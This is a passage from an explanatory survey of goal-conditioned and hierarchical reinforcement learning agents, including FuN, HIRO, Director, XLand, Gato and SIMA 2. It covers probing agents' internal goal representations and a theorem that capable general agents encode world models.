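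If half of the recorded episodes in the invented example were gambles, V is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The safe action then has an advantage of 2.5, and the gamble has an advantage of −2.5 whether it wins or loses, because Q averages over the outcomes. In the robot arm's recordings, picking up the object would have a positive advantage even though those episodes earned nothing. This protection depends on how designers estimate the advantage. Gao and colleagues also offer an estimator that can give more weight to what happened in each episode. At the extreme, a winning gamble would have an estimated advantage of 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so the original problem would return.

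In *π∗0.6* (2025; conference version by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), the robotics company Physical Intelligence used advantages to train a robot model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The training method, RECAP, reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no indicator of whether it exceeds a threshold. *ExToken* (2026) explains that RECAP trains a single policy to act both with and without the indicator. The policy can therefore learn from human demonstrations and from the robot's own attempts, including poor ones, and keep improving as the robot gathers experience. Earlier work tried to get better actions by amplifying the indicator's influence when the model was in use, but Physical Intelligence warns that strong amplification can make a robot's behaviour aggressive.

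This robot's instruction input specifies the task, and its indicator input specifies how well to do it. The value function that labelled the training data determines what counts as doing the task well, and neither input can change that standard.

### Changing the amount does not change the goal

The better-aligned agents pass the swap test for amounts of reward. But an agent trained in a ring where room 2 gives a reward of 1 can be asked only for 1 or 0, and neither request specifies room 4. A request for 0 doesn't send the agent to any particular room, because standing still and wandering between rooms 3 and 5 both give a reward of 0.

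Requesting a low reward instead of a high one comes closest to giving the agent a new goal. Paster and colleagues' agent could win or lose at Connect Four almost every time, depending on the reward requested. An agent that loses on purpose seems to have a different goal, but it could do this only because the recorded games included losses and the reward function scored them at −1.

Designers can add other inputs. Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on commands that specify how the return should compare with a given number. These commands still concern only the amount of return. Schmidhuber also allows commands that specify a state to reach. An agent trained this way can change its destination, but it uses an ordinary goal input to do so, like those of universal value functions.

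The Seaquest result passes the novelty test only in a narrow sense, because the agent was asked for a new amount of reward under the same goal. Gao and colleagues add that users can't tell in advance which request will work best.

The evidence of sharing is better here, since low-scoring episodes helped the Decision Transformer earn high scores on Breakout. However, new facts spread badly. If the passage between rooms 0 and 1 closes, the agent's next attempt adds an example of stepping clockwise and earning 0. The old recordings all still pair that step with a return of 1, and the method doesn't correct them. The agent would keep walking into the closed passage until someone removed the old recordings or new ones outweighed them, unless its transformer had learned to react to a failed step in its recent history.

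For the location test, the requested amount of reward is easy to find and overwrite, though the attention results show that overwriting it may have little effect. The definition of reward is harder to find. Zhou and colleagues prove that two environments with different reward functions can produce exactly the same training data once rewards are summed into returns, so the network may be unable to learn which events were rewarded. To send the agent to room 5, designers would have to recalculate every return in the log and retrain the agent, whereas an agent with successor features needs only new weights.

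Schmidhuber suggests that once an agent has learned to earn high returns, designers can copy its successful behaviour into a smaller network that receives no commands. The copy would act as the original does when asked for a high return, but it would have no input for requesting a different one.

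## Subgoals passed from a manager network to a worker network

In the agents discussed so far, a person or a training program chose the goal input. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a network within the agent, called the *manager*, chooses it for a second network, called the *worker*. The manager sets a subgoal, such as reaching the next doorway, and the worker, which is a goal-conditioned policy, picks actions to reach it. Such an agent contains a goal input even if its designers only ever give it one task.

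### Feudal reinforcement learning

Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, described an early version of this method, which they used to find a goal in a 32-by-32 maze. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, with a manager for each area at every level. A manager commands the level below to move to the next area north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current area. Only the lowest level moves the agent.

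The *reward hiding* rule has a manager reward the level below for carrying out its command, whether or not this brings the agent closer to the goal. The lower levels can therefore learn to move east reliably before the agent has ever found the goal. Under a second rule, *information hiding*, each level receives only the command from the level directly above it, and managers receive only as much detail about the maze as their commands require.

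The feudal agent learned more slowly than an ordinary one at first but much faster later. The pattern was similar after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. The lower levels had already learned how to get around, so the agent explored efficiently once it had slowly learned not to search in the old place. Dayan and Hinton did little tuning, so the size of the advantage is not very meaningful. They acknowledge that the lower levels must also learn to carry out commands that the current goal never requires, which is wasteful for a single task. They expected the method to be more useful where tasks can change.

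### FeUdal Networks

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a version called FuN from neural networks. The manager and worker share a network that processes the screen. The manager turns its output into a latent state s and sets a subgoal g, which is a direction in the space of latent states. The worker's reward for following subgoals is

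r_t = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1, …, c

Here s_t − s_{t−i} is the change in the latent state over the last i steps, g_{t−i} is the subgoal from i steps ago, and c is 10. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. If the subgoal is (1, 0) and the latent state changes by (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. A change of (6, 8) also gives 0.6, because the cosine depends only on direction. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions as subgoals because a worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many situations.

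The manager learns only from the game's reward. It moves its subgoals towards changes in the latent state that led to better returns than expected. Errors in the worker's actions don't train the manager. If they did, the subgoals could become internal signals with no meaning of their own.

FuN did especially well on games that require planning far ahead. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it cleared the first room in under 200 million steps, while an ordinary recurrent network needed over 300 million. Several of FuN's subgoals in that room corresponded to useful waypoints, including the ladder and the key. The ordinary network did better on Seaquest and Breakout, where immediate rewards matter more.

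The researchers also recorded the manager's subgoals during a game of Seaquest, then replaced the manager's output with one of them for a whole episode. Different subgoals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one made it surface for air.

However, FuN trains its worker to maximise a weighted sum of the game's reward and a reward for following subgoals. The worker therefore learns part of the overall objective, and changing the subgoal can't remove it. A version whose worker received only the subgoal reward scored lower.

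### HIRO: subgoals as target states

FuN must learn its latent space at the same time as its worker learns to move through it, so early subgoals carry little meaning. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this with HIRO, whose subgoals are target states in the agent's raw observations. For a simulated four-legged robot, the manager outputs a desired change g in the position of the body and limbs, and the worker's reward is

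r_t = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖

which is minus the distance still to go. If the subgoal is "4 metres east" and the robot moves 1 metre east, the program updates it to "3 metres east", so the target stays in the same place.

HIRO reuses old experience, but the worker has changed since that experience was recorded. Suppose the manager once set the subgoal "4 metres east", but an untrained worker stumbled 1 metre north. From this record, the manager would learn that the subgoal leads north, although the current worker would go east. HIRO therefore replaces the old subgoal with whichever of ten candidates would make the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions, here perhaps "1 metre north". The candidates are the original subgoal, the change that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change. Hindsight relabelling instead changes the goal to the outcome. *Guided Cooperation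 in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that HIRO's kind of relabelling worked better in an ant maze, a standard test with a four-legged robot.

HIRO reached the end of a U-shaped corridor in 99% of attempts. It succeeded 92% of the time when the robot had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and cross over it. A policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress. When Nachum and colleagues gave HIRO a learned subgoal space like FuN's, its success fell to 0% on all three tasks. However, they tested only their own reconstruction of one part of FuN, and positions work unusually well as subgoals in these tasks. Raw images would probably work much worse.

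Another of their experiments tested how much the worker's skills depend on the task. They trained a worker on random subgoals, froze it, and then trained only the manager. This helped in a simple apple-gathering task but hurt in the harder navigation tasks. Nachum and colleagues attribute the worse results to those tasks requiring different movements at different stages. A worker trained separately from the manager's task may therefore lack skills the task needs.

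### Director: subgoals that people can look at

Director, from Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, sets subgoals in the latent space of a Dreamer-style world model. A latent state has 1,024 numbers, too many for the manager to choose well. A separate network therefore compresses each state into a code made up of eight choices with eight options each, which allows about 17 million codes. Every eight steps, the manager picks a code and the network expands it into a full latent state g. The worker's reward in latent state s is

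r = g·s / m², where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s‖

This equals the cosine when g and s have the same length. If s points in the same direction as g but is half as long, the reward is 0.5, so the worker has to match the length of g as well as its direction.

In the method's standard form, the worker never receives the task's reward. The manager maximises that reward plus a small bonus for reaching states that the compression network reconstructs badly, which suggests they are new.

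Hafner and colleagues tested Director in four mazes with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot could sense only its own body and the view from a first-person camera, and it earned reward only at the goal. Director learned all four mazes, while Dreamer, which has no hierarchy, learned only the smallest. In another test, the agent had to step on up to six coloured pads in the correct order to receive any reward. Director learned every version, while Plan2Explore failed completely with six pads.

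Because the world model has a decoder, people can view the subgoals as images. In the survival game Crafter, the subgoals showed an inventory with more wood in it and later, as night fell, a cave to hide in. In a walking task, they showed a body leaning forward above a shifting floor, and the worker produced the leg movements. But each subgoal describes a complete state, so the manager can't specify the inventory without also specifying the scenery. Hafner and colleagues suggest using masks to select the relevant parts.

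### How the arrangement can collapse

An agent can earn a task's full reward without dividing decisions between the manager and the worker. If the reward is in room 2 of the ring, the manager could choose every move by setting a new subgoal at each step, and the worker would learn only to take single steps. Alternatively, the worker could learn to walk to room 2 whatever its subgoal was, and so wouldn't respond to a new one.

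Similar failures occur with *options*, which are sub-policies that each include a rule for when to stop. A higher-level policy chooses between them. Vezhnevets and colleagues report that when an agent learns its options and the higher-level policy together from the task's reward, it tends towards a trivial solution in which either one option does the whole task or the higher-level policy changes option at every step. Researchers usually add penalties to prevent this.

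To keep the worker from ignoring its subgoal, FuN scores the worker's actions by multiplying the worker's output by an embedding of the recent subgoals, which has no constant term that could replace them. This safeguard would not help if the manager always set the same subgoal, since the worker would then be solving the task alone. FuN also trains the manager and worker separately. When Vezhnevets and colleagues instead trained the manager through the worker's errors and removed the subgoal reward, performance was much worse.

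Director's worker earns reward only for following subgoals. But on standard benchmarks, Director fully matched DreamerV2, the version of Dreamer it builds on, only when the worker also received the task's reward. As with FuN, the stricter separation lowered performance, which gives designers with only one task a reason to relax it.

### Where the benefit comes from

One possible explanation for HIRO's results is that decisions about subgoals are easier to learn than decisions about joint movements. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested this and other explanations on four tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates or pushes blocks.

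A "shadow" agent without a hierarchy trained alongside HIRO, taking 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If setting subgoals made learning easier, the shadow agent should have done worse than HIRO. When it learned from rewards added up over several steps, it performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. Without HIRO's data, agents that added up rewards in this way made almost no progress. Hierarchical agents therefore seem to benefit mainly from exploring better and collecting more useful experience.

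The team then reproduced this exploration without a manager, using two methods. The first switched at random between an agent trained on the task and an agent trained to reach random targets, letting each act for several steps at a time. The second switched between five agents trained on the same task. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks.

These results weaken the case that an agent needs separate subgoals to do well on a single task. But the researchers didn't test transfer to new tasks, where a reusable worker should help most. They also found that HIRO did consistently worse when one network with two outputs replaced the separate manager and worker networks. Their two exploration methods also did consistently worse when their separate networks were combined this way, so keeping the networks separate seems useful even without a hierarchy.

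### The manager's own goal

The worker is designed to take different subgoals as input, but the managers in FuN, HIRO and Director have no input that specifies the final objective. If the reward moved, the worker's skills would remain useful, but the manager would keep directing the agent to the old location until it was retrained, as Dreamer's actor would. Dayan and Hinton's agent behaved similarly when they moved the goal.

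Reading the subgoals may not reveal the final objective either. In one of Director's 3D mazes, the agent is rewarded for collecting an object and then teleports to a random place. The decoded subgoals show the teleport animation. An observer who couldn't see the reward function might conclude that the agent's objective was to teleport.

A new fact about the world can require changes to both the manager and the worker. Suppose the passage between rooms 0 and 1 closes. HIRO's relabelling changes the subgoals in old records but keeps their outcomes, so these records still show the agent walking through the passage. Director, like Dreamer, can make the correction once, in its world model, but it then has to retrain both networks.

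The separation does help when the effects of actions change but the objective doesn't. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained FuN on Atari games with each action repeated four times, then had it choose a new action at every frame. They adjusted its timing and continued training. It outperformed both agents trained from scratch and an ordinary network transferred in the same way. They argue that the manager's choice of where to go next doesn't depend on how individual actions work.

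*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) gives the final goal as an input to both the policy that chooses options and the policies that carry them out. After learning from the values of 25 goals in three rooms of a four-room world, the agent also reached goals in the fourth room efficiently, and did better there than a universal value function without the hierarchical structure. This result is stronger on the novelty test than the one Schaul and colleagues got in an unseen room, but the scores aren't directly comparable, and Arora tested only three unseen goals.

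*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses planning at several timescales instead of a trained manager. A user supplies an image of the goal when the agent runs, so the final goal is as easy to replace as a subgoal. The planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to that image.

### Subgoals that nobody labelled

Designers built the link between manager and worker in all these agents. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for subgoals in networks that had neither a manager nor a goal input. They trained models to predict the next action, and to some extent the next observation, in recordings of experts that visited coloured squares in a set order. The experts either moved through a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings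 contained no rewards and no labels for the experts' targets. But a model that can infer where an expert is going can more easily predict its next move, so training still favoured tracking the target.

In the grid, probes identified which of four subgoals an expert was pursuing more often than the 25% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from about 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. Some errors were probably unavoidable, since an expert's first steps often fit several subgoals.

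To test whether the model used this information, the researchers froze its weights and trained a small matrix U for each subgoal, this time using labels. The matrix changes the activations e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue

When the researchers switched these matrices on in the right order, the models completed longer sequences of subgoals in new orders with a high success rate. Editing worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoals in much later layers. Editing may work less well there because those layers have already begun turning the subgoal into movements.

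The researchers then added a *metacontroller*, a network that had to discover the subgoals without labels. It produces a code z that determines the matrix U, and updates the code at each step:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

Here z̃_t is a proposed new code, which replaces the old one if the switch β_t is 1 and is ignored if it is 0. During training, the metacontroller had access to the whole recording, including the future, and learned to make the frozen model's predictions more accurate. A penalty limited how much information the metacontroller could pass on. The switch came to stay near 0 for long stretches and jump towards 1 almost exactly when the expert's subgoal changed.

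The codes also worked as a rough goal input. Inserting codes that had been active when the robot reached a particular colour, partway through a run in a new layout, raised the success rate at reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a move between two colours that the experts had never visited in direct succession, success rose from 10% to 24%. Both results show that the codes affect where the robot goes, but the success rates are too low for a clear pass on the location test. The codes came from random sampling, so better ones may exist.

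Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a policy to choose codes instead of individual actions. In the grid, the agent had to visit 12 squares in order, twice as many as in the recordings, and earned a reward only at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the pretrained model had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the sequence by luck. The policy that chose codes learned to complete it with a high success rate.

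This depended on freezing the original model. When the model and metacontroller trained together, the switch usually fired once at the start and never again, much like a single option that does the whole task. Reinforcement learning on top of these models had a success rate close to zero. A likely reason is that a frozen model has already organised its predictions around subgoals, whereas a model that is still learning can change in ways that make separate codes unnecessary.

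Researchers have since tried related arrangements with language models. In *MetaCtrl* (2026), a frozen model reasons in stretches, and between them a trained controller chooses what the model should do next. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that adding the same vector to a model's activations throughout a problem works against multi-step reasoning, because different stages need different changes.

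## Generalist game agents

Generalist game agents pursue goals set by people or by a program that generates tasks, and they do so in many worlds, whereas hierarchical agents pass subgoals between their own networks, usually within one environment. Zhu describes the aim as a single agent with reusable knowledge of objects, physics and the results of actions, which it adapts to each new environment and task. Some of these agents have trained on millions of tasks, far too many to learn an unrelated policy for each, so their successes must depend on sharing something across tasks. It is less clear what they share and whether they keep the goal separate from it.

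### Formulas, demonstrations and instructions

XLand, a 3D simulation from DeepMind, generates its own landscapes, objects and games. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, wrote its goals as logical formulas. The building blocks are relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something, that apply to players, floors and coloured objects. A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a list of relations that must all hold at once. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or else get within sight of its opponent. If φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 when relation j of option i holds in state s, and 0 when it doesn't, the reward at each step is

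r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

The reward is 1 if every relation in at least one option holds, and 0 otherwise. The agent receives the formula and a first-person view but no reward signal while it plays, so it has to recognise success from what it sees.

A recurrent network summarises the agent's observations so far in a vector h, without ever receiving the goal. A separate network encodes the goal, and an attention module uses that code to select the relevant parts of h. The module does this for the whole goal and for each of its options, and estimates the return from pursuing each. If an option has a higher estimated return than the whole goal, the agent switches to the version of h selected for that option.

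This design is close to the goal slot from the first section, since the agent summarises the world first and uses the goal only to query the summary. But the goal still affects h indirectly, because it determines where the agent walks and so what its camera shows. Replacing the attention module with a simpler network lowered the agent's scores on its harder tasks by about 30%. The module also adds the separate estimates for each option, so the comparison doesn't show that keeping the goal out of the memory caused the higher scores with the module.

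AdA, a later DeepMind agent, is given its goal but often not the rules of the world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules to XLand such as "when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears", and hid some of them from the agent. AdA plays several trials of the same task. The world resets between trials but the agent's memory carries over, so it can experiment first and use the results later without any change to its weights. The earlier XLand agent kept the goal separate, but AdA's network merges the image, the goal, any visible rules, the last action and the last reward into one vector at every step, before they reach the memory.

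Gato infers its task from an example. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a transformer, to imitate recordings of specialist reinforcement learning agents, along with text and captioned images. Different tasks can involve the same robot and the same kind of observation, so Gato sometimes needs a prompt to identify the task, whereas the Multi-Game Decision Transformer can identify it from the screen. In training, a quarter of the sequences began with an excerpt from another episode of the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of the episode, which often shows the goal. In use, Gato receives part of a successful demonstration as its prompt. The demonstration also contains information about the layout, the body and the expert's habits, so a new prompt can change more than the goal.

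SIMA and SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "Go to the campfire", using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes SIMA, which learned language from scratch and was limited to the vocabulary of its annotated recordings. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the second version, which is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model. It can find "the house colored like a ripe tomato", follow instructions in French or emojis, and look for an object that the user has sketched. Most of its gameplay data came from people. Some described their actions afterwards, which resembles hindsight relabelling, and others followed live instructions from a second person. Its final training stage was reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

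| Agent | Goal input | Training | What was new in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agent | logical formula | 3.4 million tasks, 200 billion steps | games and landscapes, with familiar relations and objects |
| AdA | logical formula, with some rules hidden | pool of 25 billion tasks, 100 billion steps | combinations of goal, rules and landscape |
| Gato | demonstration | 604 tasks, 63 million recorded episodes | block shapes; four whole tasks, after retraining |
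| SIMA | short instructions | hundreds of basic instructions in several games | whole games |
| SIMA 2 | language and images | people's play in ten environments, then reinforcement learning | whole games, with new graphics, menus and mechanics |

The XLand step and task counts come from DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021).

### New goals and new worlds

The XLand agent earned some reward in 95% of its test tasks, though a single rewarded step out of 900 was enough to count. Humans couldn't solve the rest either, mostly because those tasks required making another player hold something or stand somewhere. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference level set by other trained agents, not by optimal play. These results suggest that the agent passes the swap test and part of the novelty test. The test goals were new combinations of relations the agent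 already knew.

Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, some well outside the training range. In one, the target was on a high floor with no ramp to it, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze it in place with a gadget, and walked up. In another task, a chasm separated the agent from an object it had to get near. The agents fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had contained such a trap, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assume they cannot get stuck. Getting near an object was a familiar goal, so the fault was in what the agents had learned about the world.

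AdA had to learn about the world during the test. On 1,000 tasks from the same generator as its training tasks, extra trials raised its score in over 80% of cases. On 30 hand-made tasks, its scores rose from trial to trial about as steeply as those of human players. In one of these, some pairs of objects disappear when they meet. AdA tried different combinations until it found the solution or reached a dead end, then repeated successful solutions more efficiently in later trials. It failed at a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. When Bauer and colleagues increased the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion, networks of the same size did better, especially on the hardest tests.

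Gato reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 training tasks, and stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as a specialist. New tasks were harder, as its input could hold only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for an informative demonstration. Reed and colleagues therefore kept four tasks out of training and fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on demonstrations of each. Its broad training helped it learn to swing up a pole and to assemble parts with a robot arm, but on the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better.

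SIMA 2's tests mostly set familiar kinds of goals, such as gathering wood or fighting, in unfamiliar games. The games were ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, where the tests used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2 beat SIMA by over 10% (apparently percentage points) in each game. In ASKA, SIMA could do little more than open the map or pick up an object beside it. In Minecraft, SIMA completed only two of the 50 kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed 26.

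The SIMA Team also recruited video game players who had never tried ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching this level but warns against direct comparison, because people more often ran out of time, while the agents explored badly, and the samples contained only 25 and 16 tasks. In the ten training environments, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to experienced players. NYU professor Julian Togelius calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode" in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

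### Changing the goal partway through

Stooke and colleagues ran a nearly pure version of the swap test. In training, the XLand agent had always had one goal per episode. They gave it one goal for the first third of a longer episode, replaced it with another, and scored only the second part. They then repeated this with an agent whose memory they erased when the goal changed. Over 500 simple tasks, the two did almost equally well, so memories of the old goal did not interfere with pursuing the new one.

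But those memories don't seem to have helped either. The agent had spent 450 steps in that world before its goal changed, so if it remembered the layout, it should have had a head start over an agent with an empty memory. It passed the swap test cleanly but showed no sign of passing the sharing test. Perhaps the tasks were too simple for remembering the layout to matter, or perhaps the memory had kept only what the first goal required.

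One recorded episode is more encouraging. The agent was about to put a black pyramid on an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Its goal also allowed it to place the pyramid near a yellow sphere. Its estimated return for that option jumped, and it took the pyramid there instead. An observation made while pursuing one option had immediately changed its behaviour towards another. Both options were in the formula from the start, though, so yellow spheres were relevant to its goal even before it saw one.

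AdA would suit a stricter test in which it discovers a rule while pursuing one goal and then receives a different goal that depends on the same rule. In Bauer and colleagues' experiments, the goal stays the same for every trial in an episode, and the memory resets before the next episode. AdA clearly learns facts and uses them, but we can't tell from its scores whether it could use those facts to pursue a second goal.

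The evidence of sharing is better when the weights can change. Every robot recording in Gato's original training showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. Reed and colleagues then fine-tuned Gato on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated examples. Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data. That network moved towards the blue block but almost never built a stable stack. Gato evidently kept skills from the old goal that helped with the new one. But because fine-tuning changed Gato's weights, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of changing only the goal input.

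Sharing also hurt performance on Atari. Gato beat the average human at 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44. Reed and colleagues think a larger model might close the gap. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework".

SIMA 2 can practise on its own, with one Gemini model setting tasks and another scoring the attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, it initially passed fewer than a quarter and eventually passed them all. It also practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a world model that produces interactive environments. Its scores then rose on most of a separate set of tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Because both the tasks and the scenery were new, the agent did transfer what it had learned, but this was mostly a general ability to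 find things and walk to them.

### What SIMA 2 inherited from Gemini

SIMA 2 handles new instructions better than any of the other agents, but little of this ability comes from reinforcement learning. Gemini, the model it is built on, could already connect "ripe tomato" with "red" before it had ever controlled a game. If SIMA 2 keeps instructions separate from knowledge of the world, that separation may come from Gemini's earlier training on text, images and video.

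Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on their prompts. So the gameplay data and the later reinforcement learning supplied much of the skill needed to act. The results in new games probably combine this skill with Gemini's existing knowledge. Gemini had learned from the large amount of Minecraft material on the web, while ASKA, which first became available in June 2024, was much less familiar.

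Training Gemini to act in games also damaged some of its existing knowledge. The SIMA Team tried to limit this by mixing the gameplay data with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on. The table shows how far scores fell relative to the original model.

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
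| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The team calls these losses minor, but the loss in mathematics seems larger than that. The losses don't count against SIMA 2 on the swap test, because giving it a new instruction doesn't change its weights. As with TD-MPC2, however, retraining the network to add goals can damage its existing knowledge.

For longer tasks, Gemini Pro served as a manager, periodically reviewing recent video and sending SIMA 2 its next instruction. The two systems built a campfire by following a diagram. This setup resembles FeUdal Networks, except that the subgoals are sentences, so a person can read or replace them.

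### Looking for the goal inside the network

Stooke and colleagues also clustered the XLand agent's activations from 30,000 episodes, without using labels for the facts they were looking for. They then predicted from the cluster alone whether each fact was true, and counted a fact as present in the activations if the predictions were at least 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

The results partly matched the design. The recurrent network's output, but not the goal encoder's, showed whether the agent was holding something and whether the episode had just begun. The number of options in the goal was clear in the goal encoder but not in the attention module's output. The agent also represented whether it was currently earning reward, which it could only have determined by comparing the scene with the formula.

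However, no part of the network showed the state of every relation in the goal, including relations in options the agent might not be pursuing. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's grasp of the world as "very good, but focused". If they are right, what the agent keeps track of depends on its current aim, even though its memory never receives the goal. Clustering is a coarse method, and a probe trained on the missing relations might have found them. The researchers also only read the activations, while the location test requires editing them.

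*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds. The model received a single text description of the whole grid, including the walls and the goal square, and chose one step at a time towards that square. Rotating the grid or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change its performance.

The researchers trained probes on the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning. A probe that was a small neural network identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On 11-by-11 grids it identified 76%, while a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, identified 39%, so the map is not stored in a simple form. The probes placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but recovered the walls only roughly.

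Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Over the same interval, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%.

On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the true grid were correct on the decoded map, as one would expect if the agent were pursuing the right goal with an imprecise picture of the grid. This figure probably overstates how well the decoded map explains the mistakes. In an open grid, shifting the goal by a square or two can make a bad move look good by chance, and the true grid generally predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did.

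Keys influenced the model's behavior even when they didn't help it reach the instructed goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, this tendency comes from the weights, and changing the instruction would not remove it.

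To test whether the model used the information the probes had read, the researchers copied in activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing one layer's activations at the positions the probes had read from had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing them at the grid text is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and replacing them just before the answer may paste in a different answer. The experiments were preliminary, but so far the researchers can read the goal's location in places where editing it does not make the model head somewhere else.

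## A theorem that competence at many goals encodes the dynamics

Someone with the full table of the ring's values can redraw its map. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone determine the approximate probability of every transition in its environment, whatever the agent's architecture or training.

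The result bears on an old dispute about whether an intelligent agent needs an internal model of the world. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it could do without one because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues point out that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which supposedly showed the opposite, establishes only that a certain kind of controller has a deterministic policy. Such a policy could take the same action in every state.

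### Goals, agents and the bound

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. It assumes that the agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy, that the transition probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

The agent is given goals rather than a reward function. The simplest goal is to meet a condition, such as being in a certain state or taking a certain action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of subgoals that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between sequences, where completing any one is enough. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes many steps in a fixed order, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

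Real agents rarely do as well as possible, so the theorem allows a *failure rate* δ. For every goal ψ of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy achieves ψ)

If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Theorem 1 states that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

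|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 0.5. At depth 11 the denominator is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the error is at most about 0.24. The estimate could then be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, which is nearly useless. At depth 101 the error is at most about 0.07. A much worse agent, with δ = 0.9, gives the same bound if it handles goals of depth 901.

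Rare events are harder to estimate. If P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent doesn't need to distinguish an event this rare from an impossible one.

### Reading a probability from a choice

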